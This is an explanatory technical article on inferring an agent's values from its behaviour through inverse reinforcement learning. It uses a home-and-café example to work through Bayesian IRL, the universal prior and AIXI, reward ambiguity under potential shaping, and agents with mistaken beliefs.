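# Inferring Other Agents' Values from Their Behaviour under a Universal Prior

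## Inferring what an agent wants from what it does

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's values from its behaviour. The agent doing the inferring is the observer, and the agent it watches, which may be a person, an animal or a machine, is the observed agent. Researchers usually represent the observed agent's values by a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define IRL as inferring "the reward function of an agent, given its policy or observed behavior". The problem is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning runs in the opposite direction, with a designer supplying the reward function and the machine having to find the behaviour that earns the most reward.

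Behaviour alone is rarely enough to identify what an agent wants, because many different reward functions fit the same actions. An observer therefore needs a way to rank them. The universal prior, a very general ranking from the theory of computation, gives more weight to hypotheses that can be expressed as shorter computer programs.

The problem goes back to Stuart Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Russell worked out which reward functions make a given behaviour optimal and offered three algorithms for choosing among them. They wanted to use this to find out what natural systems such as animals are optimising, and to teach machines skills by letting them watch experts. Rawat and Rust recount in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that economists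 independently developed much the same work under another name, and that the two fields ended up with very similar equations.

### A person, a home and a café

In a simple example, a person is either at home or at a café, and at each step can stay or move, which always takes them to the other place. The environment consists of the possible situations (or states), the available actions, and the rule that determines which state follows each action in each state. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in every state, such as "move when at home, stay when at the café". If the person never acts at random, there are only four possible policies.

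Now for the values. Suppose that each step spent staying at the café earns a reward of 1 and that everything else earns 0. Suppose also that the person cares somewhat less about later rewards than about earlier ones. The discount factor measures how much less. Here it is 0.9, so a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of the same reward now, a reward two steps away for 0.81, and so on. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts in that state and follows that policy. For a person who goes to the café and stays there, the two values are:

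value of being at the café = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

value of being at home = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

The second line is a case of Bellman's equation, the basic tool of the field. Under the best policy, the value of a state is the reward for the best action there plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. We can also use the equation to check that the policy is the best one. Staying at home for one more step and then leaving would be worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which is less than the 9 for leaving at once. Stepping out of the café and coming straight back would also be worth 8.1, which is less than the 10 for staying there.

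Regret is the reward lost, by the true reward function, through following a given policy instead of the best one. For a policy π, a reward function R and a starting state s, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write it as the best achievable value minus the value of π:

regret(π, R, s) = V\*(R, s) − V(π, R, s)

| Policy | Value from home | Value from café | Regret from home | Regret from café |
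|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move when at home, stay at the café | 9 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Always move | 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Stay at home, move when at the café | 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 |

(The person who always moves visits the café every other step, but never stays, and so earns nothing.)

### Why not just copy?

An observer could record what the person does in each state and do the same, without inferring the person's values. Machine-learning researchers call this behavioural cloning. An approach like this is enough if the observer only wants to do as well as the person in the same surroundings. Even IRL algorithms don't always need to identify the agent's values. Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their method finds a policy that performs close to the expert's, as scored by the expert's own reward function, although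 it may never recover that function.

Copying breaks down when the observer has to do better than the observed agent. Suppose the person likes the café as before but is forgetful, and when at home remembers to set out only half the time. From home, the forgetful policy is worth about 8.2 instead of 9. An observer who copies it copies the regret of 0.8 along with it. An observer who knows the reward function simply goes to the café. (It must first have worked out that the dawdling is a lapse and not a mild fondness for home, and that turns out to be much the harder part.)

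Copying also fails when the environment changes. Suppose roadworks block the way to the café, so anyone who sets out on foot has to return home, but a friend with a car drives anyone who stays at home to the café. The copied policy still prescribes moving when at home, so it never reaches the café, and its regret from home is 9. An observer who knows the reward function makes a new plan, waits for the car, and gets the full 9. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this contrast as the reason for doing IRL, and they score an inferred reward function by the regret it causes in the worst of several environments. In a demonstration in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), a cloned policy produces "quite meaningless behaviors" after a move to a new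 environment.

Economists face the same difficulty with real people. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has changed little. Records of what Danes bought under that tax cannot by themselves show what they would buy under a lower one. As Rawat and Rust describe, Gillingham and colleagues (2022) instead estimated the preferences behind the purchases, then computed what people with those preferences would do at other tax rates. The model implied that a lower tax on new cars, together with a higher tax on petrol, would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. Such a forecast requires some estimate of people's preferences, and its accuracy depends on how good that estimate is.

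An observer may also want to act on the observed agent's behalf. Asking for instructions may not be enough, because people cannot necessarily articulate their values, as Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. He concludes that a machine built to serve those values will have to act while uncertain what they are.

### Weighing the candidates

An observer can express its uncertainty about an agent's values as probabilities. Ramachandran and Amir introduced this Bayesian form of IRL in 2007. The observer starts with a prior, which gives each reward function a probability before any observation. It then calculates each reward function's likelihood, which is the probability that an agent with that reward function would behave as the observed agent did. Multiplying each reward function's prior probability by its likelihood, and rescaling so that the results add up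 to 1, gives the posterior, which is the probability of each reward function given the behaviour.

The person may be a café-lover, who earns 1 for each step they stay at the café, or a homebody, who earns 1 for each step they stay at home. The observer gives each hypothesis a prior of one half. To get a likelihood, it must assume how values lead to actions. Ramachandran and Amir assumed that agents mostly choose better actions but sometimes slip. In the simplest version, the probability of an action is proportional to *e* raised to the power of that action's value.

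For a café-lover at home, moving is worth 9 and staying 8.1, so the probability of moving is 0.71. For a homebody at home, moving is worth 8.1 and staying 10, so the probability of moving is 0.13. When the observer sees the person leave the house, the posterior probability that the person is a café-lover becomes 0.71 / (0.71 + 0.13), or about 0.85. Next the observer sees the person stay at the café, which has probability 0.87 for a café-lover and 0.29 for a homebody, so the posterior rises to 0.94.

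In this example, two observations mostly determined the result and the prior hardly mattered, because the observer considered only two hypotheses and they predicted different behaviour. When two reward functions make the observed behaviour equally likely, the likelihoods cancel, and the ratio of their posteriors equals the ratio of their priors however long the observer watches. Where the prior comes from therefore matters a great deal for an observer that considers every reward function.

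### A prior over everything

The universal prior is an attempt to settle that question once, for every subject. Its guiding idea is Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. To apply it one needs a measure of simplicity, and the standard choice is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives the definition as:

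K(x) = the smallest ℓ(p) such that U(p) = x

Here x is a string of symbols, p is a program, ℓ(p) is its length in bits, and U is the reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because there is no shorter way to produce it than writing it out. Anything that can be written as a string, including a reward function, has a Kolmogorov complexity. No algorithm can compute K in general, though a long enough search will bring an estimate down towards it.

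The mathematician Ray Solomonoff turned this measure into a probability. Imagine feeding the reference machine a program made of random coin flips. The universal prior of x is the probability that the machine's output begins with x:

ξ(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x

A program of 10 bits contributes 1/1024, and each further bit halves the contribution. The sum includes only minimal programs, so padding a program with useless bits adds nothing to it. The shortest program for x contributes 2^(−K(x)), so ξ(x) is at least that large. Simple things therefore start with high probability, and everything a program can produce starts with a nonzero probability.

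All of this seems to depend on the choice of machine, since a task that takes ten bits in one programming language may take a thousand in another. The invariance theorem limits the damage. If U and V are two universal machines, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|Kᵤ(x) − Kᵥ(x)| ≤ c

This is because each machine can run an interpreter for the other. Adding the interpreter to the start of any program written for V turns it into a program for U, and the interpreter's length is the same for every program. The constant therefore depends on the two machines and not on x. It can still be very large. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it has no upper bound across all pairs of languages, which could cause problems when the objects of interest are themselves small.

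Hutter built an agent on this foundation and called it AIXI. At every step AIXI takes the universal prior over all computable environments, discards those that conflict with what it has seen so far, and follows the policy π that maximises

the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) × V(π, q) over all remaining environments q

where V(π, q) is the total reward that π would collect if q were the true environment. AIXI is an ideal and not a design, because no computer can carry out the sum. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, are careful about the sense in which it is optimal. Other agents beat it in particular environments, but none has a higher expected reward when the universal prior supplies the weights. AIXI also has an advantage that an IRL observer lacks. Its own reward arrives as part of its input at every step. Someone watching the café-goer sees a person walk, sit and stay, and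 never sees the 1.

### What the universal prior does well

The strongest argument for the universal prior is a theorem about prediction. Suppose an observer reads a sequence one symbol at a time and uses ξ to give a probability to each next symbol. If some program generates the sequence, then the observer's total error, summed over the whole infinite future, is finite. Hutter derives the bound:

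the sum over all steps of (1 − probability given to the true next symbol)² ≤ ½ ln 2 × K(x)

For example, if the shortest program for the sequence is 100 bits long, the total can never exceed 35. Each time the observer assigns the true next symbol a probability below 1/2, it adds more than 1/4 to the total, so this can happen at most 138 times.

The proof is short. The probability that ξ gives to the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities it gives to the successive symbols. This product cannot fall below 2^(−K(x)), because the sum that defines ξ includes the true program with at least that much weight. Every poor prediction shrinks the product, so the number of poor predictions is limited. A similar bound holds when chance plays a part, provided that some program can compute the probabilities. Changing the reference machine does little harm here, because it lengthens the shortest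 program by at most c bits and so raises the bound on total error by at most about 0.35c, however long the sequence is.

A person's movements form a sequence too. If a program of moderate length could generate them, an observer with the universal prior and unlimited computing power would soon predict the person's next move almost perfectly. But an observer who wants to help the person, or to act for them when roadworks block the usual route, also needs to know what the person wants. In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) distinguish predicting what comes next, for which any program with the right output will do, from identifying an explanatory hypothesis, for which the choice of program matters. Solomonoff's method is primarily for prediction, and it averages over many programs without settling on any of them. Solomonoff's convergence theorem bounds errors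 about the next symbol, but not errors about any reward function inside the program that produced it.

There is some reason to hope that a prior this good at predicting what an agent will do also identifies what the agent values. Ng and Russell observed that a reward function is often a much shorter description of behaviour than a policy is. In a city with thousands of street corners, a full policy lists a turn for every corner, while "likes cafés", plus a map and a method of planning, fits in a few lines. A prior that favours short descriptions might therefore find the one that includes the agent's values.

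## Why many reward functions explain the same rational behaviour

Suppose for now that the observed agent is rational, so its policy maximises discounted reward. Suppose also that the observer knows the environment and the discount factor, and has watched long enough to know what the agent does in every state. The observer still cannot work out the reward function. The home-and-café example is small enough to show exactly which reward functions remain possible.

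The person moves when at home and stays when at the café. A reward function for this environment consists of four numbers. Let *a* be the reward for staying at home, *b* for moving to the café, *c* for staying at the café and *d* for moving home. Under the person's policy, being at the café is worth 10c and being at home is worth b + 9c. The policy is optimal if no other action would do better in either place, which gives two conditions:

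staying at home is no better than leaving: a ≤ 0.1b + 0.9c

leaving the café is no better than staying: d ≤ 1.9c − 0.9b

Any four rewards that satisfy both conditions explain the behaviour perfectly. The true rewards (0, 0, 1, 0) satisfy them by margins of 0.9 and 1.9. Ng and Russell showed that in any finite environment, the reward functions that fit a policy are the solutions to a set of linear inequalities like these.

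### Zero, constants and units

If all four numbers are zero, both conditions hold. Every policy is optimal for an agent that earns nothing whatever it does. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that more observation does not help, because the zero reward function fits any behaviour in any number of environments. A method also cannot reliably detect this reward function. An agent with no preferences might happen to act exactly like a café-lover, so a method that always recognised indifferent agents would sometimes misjudge café-lovers. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to find the right answer only when the true reward is not constant. Ruling out the zero reward function is a sensible convention, because an observer that planned with it would have no reason to prefer the best policy to the worst.

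Adding the same constant to every reward also doesn't change behaviour. If each of the four rewards goes up by 3, the value of every policy goes up by 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30, so the policies keep the same order. (This assumes that the agent cannot end the process early. If the person could leave town permanently and earn nothing afterwards, an extra 3 per step would be a reason to stay.) Multiplying every reward by 2 doubles every value and also preserves the order. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in dollars or in cents. They remove both ambiguities by shifting and rescaling each reward function so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, which turns (1, 2, 3, 4) into (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). Getting the constant or the unit wrong never causes regret, because the optimal policies are the same in every environment.

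### Potential shaping

In 1999 Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described a less obvious change that also preserves behaviour. Choose any function Φ that gives a number, called a potential, to each state. Then pay the agent when it moves to a state of higher potential and charge it when it moves to a lower one:

r′ = r + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(state)

Here γ is the discount factor. To see why the optimal policies stay the same, suppose that the agent starts in state s₀ and passes through s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. The extra terms, each discounted to the start, add up to:

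(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + (γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)) + …

The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next, and the last term shrinks to zero because γ is below 1, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy by the same amount, which depends only on where the agent starts, so the best policy is still the best.

In the example, let Φ be 0 at home and 5 at the café.

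| Action | Leads to | True reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | Home | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Move to the café | Café | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Stay at the café | Café | 1 | 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Move home | Home | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | −5 |

Taken literally, the last column describes a different person, who loves the walk to the café, mildly enjoys being there and hates the walk back. But the best policy is the same. Staying at the café forever is now worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5, which is the old 10 minus the café's potential. Home is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, as before. The two conditions still hold by the same margins, 0.9 and 1.9.

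The difference matters once the environment changes. The roadworks in the earlier example have the same effect as swapping the two controls at home, so "move" now leaves the person at home and "stay" takes them to the café. Suppose the observer makes a new plan using the shaped table. In that table, pressing "move" at home earns 4.5 at every step for ever, which is worth 45. Pressing "stay" earns nothing and leads to the café, where the best plan is to go straight home for −5 and then press "move" for ever, which is worth −5 + 0.9 × 45 = 35.5. Pressing "stay" first is therefore worth only 0.9 × 35.5 = 31.95. So the observer's plan keeps the person at home, pressing "move" for ever and earning no true reward, when 9 was available. A person who starts at the café loses the full 10, because the plan takes them home.

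The harm comes from working out the shaping terms for one environment and using the resulting table in another, not from the shaping formula itself. After the roadworks, pressing "move" at home no longer leads to a higher potential, so the formula would add 0 there instead of 4.5. An observer that kept the formula and recomputed the table would go to the café. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the 1999 guarantee covers every environment, provided that the reward depends on the state the agent actually reaches. But an observer that infers rewards from behaviour has only a table, and cannot tell from it which part is reward and which part is potential.

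Many papers on reward learning do not consider this ambiguity, according to *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025). The ambiguity became a problem when researchers tried to use the recovered rewards for other purposes, such as planning in a new environment.

### What an agent's slips reveal

An agent that sometimes slips gives more away than one that never does. Suppose that the person is noisily rational, following the same exponential rule as in the Bayesian example, so that a café-lover leaves home with probability 0.71 and stays at the café with probability 0.87. The observer can run this calculation backwards. The natural logarithm of 0.71 / 0.29 is about 0.9, and that of 0.87 / 0.13 is about 1.9. These are the differences in value between the two actions in each place, so the two inequalities become two equations:

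0.1b + 0.9c − a = 0.9

1.9c − 0.9b − d = 1.9

The zero reward function no longer fits, because a person with no preferences would choose at random. But two equations cannot determine four unknowns. The true rewards and the shaped rewards both satisfy the equations, because shaping changes the values of all the actions in a state by the same amount, which leaves the differences between them unchanged.

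The same count works in general, as Cao and colleagues explain. With n states and k actions there are n × k unknown rewards. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state, and a potential also consists of one number for each state. Their theorem makes this exact for an agent that allows for its own future randomness when it values a state. Pick any number v(s) for each state. Then exactly one reward function produces the observed policy π and gives each state the value v(s):

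r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × the expected value of v(next state)

Here λ measures how noisy the agent is. Two reward functions therefore lead to the same noisy behaviour if and only if they differ by potential shaping. Adding a constant is the special case in which every state has the same potential. The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar established the corresponding result in 2002 for models in which people's choices only seem random, because the researcher cannot see every passing influence on them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that these models are the same as machine learning's models of noisily rational agents, and restates the result in the language of both fields. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result to environments with infinitely many states and actions.

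The observer also cannot determine the units of reward without knowing λ. Doubling every reward would normally make the agent's choices more consistent, but doubling the noise as well would cancel this effect.

If we choose v(s) = 0 everywhere, the reward for an action is λ times the logarithm of how often the agent takes it. With λ = 1, moving to the café earns −0.34 and staying at home earns −1.24, because the person moves to the café more often. This reward function fits the behaviour perfectly but contains no information beyond the policy. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that it still gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, so an observer could use it to calculate how much better off the person would be under one than under the other. This works only while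 the environment and the discount factor stay the same.

### Ambiguity that experiments can remove

Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity by whether further observation could remove them. Representational ambiguity consists of zero rewards, constants and units, and no observation removes it. Experimental ambiguity arises when two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in the environments tried so far but would lead to different behaviour in another. The shaped table is an example of experimental ambiguity. During the roadworks, a true café-lover would wait for the car, while the person the table describes would keep trying to walk.

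For a perfectly rational agent, experimental ambiguity includes much more than shaping. Suppose that the person also gets a reward of 0.8 for each step spent at home. Since 0.8 is less than 0.9, both conditions hold, and the person still goes to the café. Now suppose that the café moves to three steps away. Going there is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, while staying at home for ever is worth 8, so the person stays at home. An observer who had assumed that home was worth nothing would still send them to the café, with a regret of 0.71.

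If the observer may design the environments, it can remove all the experimental ambiguity. Amin and Singh's method first finds the best state by offering the agent choices between pairs of states and keeping the winners, then finds the worst by keeping the losers. It then offers the agent a choice between remaining in some other state and gambling between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 70% chance of the best state, the other state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. One experiment can test many states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required.

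Real observers seldom have full control over an agent's environment. Amin and Singh simulated an agent in a grid of 100 cells, with one cell worth 10 and five worth 1, and let the observer choose only where to put the walls. They also tried 1,300 ways of inferring the rewards from a single maze. Even with the best of these, the largest error in any cell's reward averaged more than 5.

### A second environment or a second discount factor

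An observer who cannot design environments may still get to see the agent in more than one. In the café example, the noisily rational person's behaviour before and during the roadworks is enough. Suppose that some table of rewards fits both. It must differ from the true table by shaping in the first environment, with some potential Φ, and also by shaping in the second, with some potential Ψ. The difference between the two tables is the same in both cases, so the shaping terms must match for every action:

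- Staying at the café leads to the café in both environments, so 0.9Φ(café) − Φ(café) = 0.9Ψ(café) − Ψ(café). The two potentials therefore agree at the café.
- Leaving the café leads home in both, so the potentials agree at home too.
- Staying at home used to lead home and now leads to the café, so 0.9Φ(home) − Φ(home) = 0.9Φ(café) − Φ(home). The potential at home therefore equals the potential at the café.

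A potential that is the same everywhere only adds a constant, so the observer has found the true rewards up to a constant.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the exact condition for two noisily rational agents with the same rewards. For each action *a*, let T₁(a) and T₂(a) be the tables of transition probabilities in the two environments, and let I be the identity matrix. Put these two blocks side by side for each action, and stack the results:

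I − γ₁T₁(a)  |  I − γ₂T₂(a)

The observer can identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the resulting matrix has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. The rank is the number of independent equations, and there are 2n unknown state values, n for each environment. Having one fewer equation than unknowns leaves only the constant undetermined. In the café example, the matrix has the required rank of 3.

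The two agents may instead live in the same environment and differ only in how much they discount the future. The condition is then that the differences between one action's transition table and every other action's, stacked together, have rank n − 1. The café example meets this condition too. A patient person and an impatient one with the same tastes would together reveal those tastes, because shaping that doesn't affect behaviour at one discount factor does affect it at the other.

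According to Rolland and colleagues, the same rank condition allows an observer to identify the reward from a single agent if the reward depends on the state and not the action. This is a strong assumption, but behaviour can sometimes refute it. If only the state mattered, a person would prefer one action to another only because of where it leads, and the pull of the café would be equally strong from both places. It is 0.9 from home and 1.9 from the café, so no reward function of this kind fits. Kang finds that adversarial IRL, a popular method that tries to learn which part of the agent's apparent reward is potential, relies on the same assumption. The method can separate out that part only if rewards depend on the state alone, actions have deterministic outcomes, the states are suitably connected and the training reaches its exact optimum. If any one of these conditions fails, the shaping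 ambiguity returns.

Sometimes an observer cannot identify an agent's reward function, however many environments they watch it in. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with a variable that evolves unaffected by the agent or by anything else, as the weather might. A café-goer who loves sunshine and one who is indifferent to it behave identically if neither can do anything about the weather. The ambiguity matters only when the observer has to make a choice that affects the weather the café-goer experiences, such as which city the café-goer should live in.

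The rank conditions also don't measure how accurate the inferred rewards will be. If the two environments are nearly the same, the matrix may have full rank and still magnify small errors in the estimated behaviour into large errors in the rewards. Cao and colleagues warn that practical use often requires equations that are stable as well as solvable.

An observer interested in a particular new environment does not need the true rewards if every reward table that fits the evidence would lead to the same behaviour there. For noisily rational agents, this means that these tables must differ only by shaping in the new environment. Whether they do can depend on which environment the observer watched the agent in. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example of two grids with the same kinds of cell in different layouts. A reward learned in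 the first grid works in both, but one learned in the second can fail in the first, even with unlimited data.

### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward of one action in each state. If one option is to buy nothing, for example, they may set its immediate reward to zero. Magnac and Thesmar proved that an observer who also knows the noisy policy, the environment and the discount factor can then work out all the other rewards. The known reward and how often the agent takes that action determine the value of each state, and the remaining action probabilities then determine the other rewards. Van der Laan and colleagues show that knowing the average reward in each state under some fixed policy is also enough.

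If the observer in the café example assumes that moving earns nothing (b = d = 0), the two equations give c = 1 and a = 0, which are the true values. If the observer instead assumes that staying earns nothing (a = c = 0), which may seem just as natural, the equations give 9 for moving to the café and −10 for moving home. This table predicts the person's behaviour equally well. After the roadworks, however, it leads to the same mistake as the shaped table, in which the person presses "move" at home for ever and loses the 9 that was available.

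Kang argues that the assumption is a normalisation, not a restriction, because it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. That is fair as long as the environment stays the same. For predictions about a new environment, the choice of action is a substantive claim about what the agent values, and the agent's behaviour in the old environment cannot test it.

### Preferring rewards that change little

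A deadline can help an observer identify someone's rewards, as a second environment can. Suppose that the café-goer has only two steps left and that the observer knows that nothing of value comes afterwards. At the last step, the person's choices depend only on the immediate rewards. At the step before, they also depend on how much better it is to be at the café than at home with one step to go. Together, the choices at these two steps determine all four rewards up to a constant. Cao and colleagues give the general condition for rewards that stay the same over time. If every state is reachable at the deadline, the observer can identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the possible sequences of actions produce n linearly independent patterns of discounted visits to the n states.

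If the rewards can change between steps, the ambiguity recurs at every step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, address this with two priors that favour simple explanations. The sparsity prior selects a sequence of rewards that reproduces the policy with as few changes as possible. An algorithm finds such a sequence exactly by working back from the deadline and making each stretch of constant rewards as long as the behaviour allows. The rank prior instead selects rewards built from as few features as possible, such as "being at home" and "being near water", with weights that vary over time. This means minimising the rank of a matrix whose columns are the reward tables at successive steps. That is hard to do exactly, so they minimise a standard substitute, the sum of the matrix's singular values. With either prior, the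 observer is sure to recover the true rewards only if they are simpler than any others that fit the policy.

Shehab and colleagues tested the sparsity prior on simulated agents in a small grid, whose rewards changed five times in 50 steps. Given the exact policy, the algorithm found all five changes. With 200,000 recorded trajectories, it found about one on average, because an explanation with fewer changes still fit the data. It needed eight million trajectories to find all five reliably.

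They then took rewards learned with the rank prior into two altered grids and measured how well the resulting policies predicted what an agent with the true rewards would do. In a grid with new walls, the log-likelihood (higher is better) was −1.252, against −1.250 for the true rewards. Two earlier IRL methods scored −1.324 and −1.355, both worse than the −1.285 from copying the old policy. In a grid with sticky cells that were hard to leave, the rank prior again came closest to the true rewards. The prior suited these agents because their rewards were built from two features, but an observer could not have known from their behaviour alone that it would.

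## When the observed agent may be mistaken or irrational

Someone walks to a café on a Monday, when it is closed. They may want coffee and think the café is open, or they may want the walk. This ambiguity did not arise earlier because the observed agent always knew how its environment worked and chose well apart from random slips. If the agent may be wrong about the world, an observer has to infer both its beliefs and its values from the same behaviour.

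Suppose the observer starts out 80% sure that the person wants coffee and 20% sure that they want a walk. Coffee-drinkers who know the opening hours stay at home, and everyone else sets out. If one coffee-drinker in ten doesn't know the hours, seeing this person set out lowers the probability that they want coffee to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.2), or about 0.29. If half of them don't know, the probability is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or about 0.67. An observer who assumes that everyone knows the hours will be certain that this person wants a walk.

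The person's next action may settle the matter, since a disappointed coffee-drinker turns back at the door. But some false beliefs leave no trace in a policy. Compare a café-lover, who earns 1 for every step that ends at the café, with a homebody, who earns 1 for every step that ends at home but has the two actions mixed up, so that they expect moving to keep them where they are and staying to take them to the other place. Both move when at home and stay when at the café. In each place, both think that their preferred action is worth 10 and the other 9, so even their slips have the same probabilities. (A real homebody would soon notice that they were sitting in a café. The example assumes that their beliefs never change.)

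### Eleven unknowns and two observations

Economists pose this as the problem of recovering three things from a policy: the discount factor, the rewards, and the transition probabilities that the agent believes in. Rawat and Rust count the numbers involved. With n states and k actions, they are:

unknown: 1 + n(k − 1) + n²k

observed: n(k − 1)

For the home and the café, that makes 11 unknowns against 2 observed quantities. The unknowns are one discount factor, two rewards (taking one action's reward in each state as given) and eight believed probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and next state. Only four of the eight probabilities are free, because the probabilities for each action in each state must add up to 1. Counting those four, all four rewards and the discount factor gives 9 unknowns, which is still far too many.

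The usual solution is to assume rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities. The observer can then estimate those probabilities from records of what happened. If the observer also knows the discount factor, only the rewards remain unknown, and the methods of the previous section apply: fixing the reward of one action in each state, restricting the rewards to a simple formula, or watching the agent in a second environment. Rawat and Rust cite further results in which the observer can also infer the discount factor, either from restrictions on the rewards or from experts who plan over different horizons.

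Rational expectations is a strong assumption. An observer who makes it will attribute every Monday walk to a taste for walking, even if the agent walks because of a mistaken belief. Rawat and Rust point out that IRL methods implicitly rely on the same assumption when they learn directly from recorded transitions without modelling the agent's beliefs.

An observer who already knows the rewards can instead infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues (2025). The researchers could reasonably assume that a server earns 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they inferred how servers believed the direction of a serve affects their chances, and attributed the servers' poor choices to distorted beliefs. Outside games, observers rarely know the rewards so well, but they might ask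 people what they expect to happen and use the answers in place of the true probabilities. That would reduce the problem to the one in the previous section, provided that people act on the beliefs they report.

### Agents that are still learning

An observer could also wait for experience to correct the agent's false beliefs, since someone who keeps finding the café closed on Mondays will stop going. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses what an observer can infer while the agent is still learning, if the observer sees the agent's actions but not its rewards.

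One version assumes only that the learner's average regret per step shrinks towards zero. Let f(T) be a limit on its total regret after T steps. If there is only one state, the observer can guess at each step that the learner's latest action is the best one. Acting on these guesses gives a total regret of at most 1 + f(T), so the observer soon does about as well as the learner. But no method is guaranteed to recover the sizes of the rewards, because for every method there is some learner for which the total error grows in proportion to T. For example, if someone tries everything on a menu and settles on tea, an observer can infer that they like tea best, but not whether coffee was a close second.

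The observer can recover the sizes if the learner chooses by the exponential rule from the earlier sections, applied to estimates that improve over time. It does this by averaging over the learner's past choices, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a guarantee for this method.

The observer may also be wrong about what the learner believed at the start. In simulations in *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026), a learner chose among four options over 2,000 rounds, and the observer misjudged how uncertain the learner initially was about one of them. The errors in the inferred rewards were largest early on and generally shrank with more observations.

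These results depend on the learner getting feedback. Even if an agent has learned all about its own environment, its beliefs about what would happen in a different one may still be unknown.

### Predicting choices when the agent's world model is unknown

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) let the observer see the agent's utility (the score the agent tries to maximise) as well as its choices, which is a large advantage over an IRL observer. They also assume that the agent always picks what is best according to its world model (its internal picture of causes and effects), and that this model is right about the effects of the agent's choices in the environment where the observer watches it. They then ask which choices the observer can rule out after the environment changes.

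In an example from Bellot and colleagues, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the records, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. Of these, A cures half and B cures all. The system then has to treat patients who all take a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. For the 40% who would have had it anyway, the cure rates stay the same. For the other 60%, the records don't show how well either treatment would work with the drug, so the system could expect each to cure anywhere from none to all of them. Across all patients, it could expect A to cure between 20% and 80%, and B between 40% and 100%. These ranges overlap, so it might choose either treatment. Bellot and colleagues write down two world models that fit all the records equally well, one in which A is better and one in which B is better.

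Their first theorem gives the exact condition for ruling a choice out. In the simplest case, where the agent knows nothing else about the patient, the observer can rule out A in favour of B if and only if

P(good pressure and cured, given B) > P(good pressure and cured, given A) + P(poor pressure)

The left side is the lowest success rate the system could expect from B, and the right side is the highest it could expect from A. The condition fails in the example because 0.4 is not greater than 0.2 + 0.6. If more than two thirds of the patients in the records had good blood pressure and the cure rates were the same, the condition would hold, and the observer could be sure that the system would not choose A.

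Records from several environments narrow the ranges. But if the system learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, the observer cannot rule out any choice.

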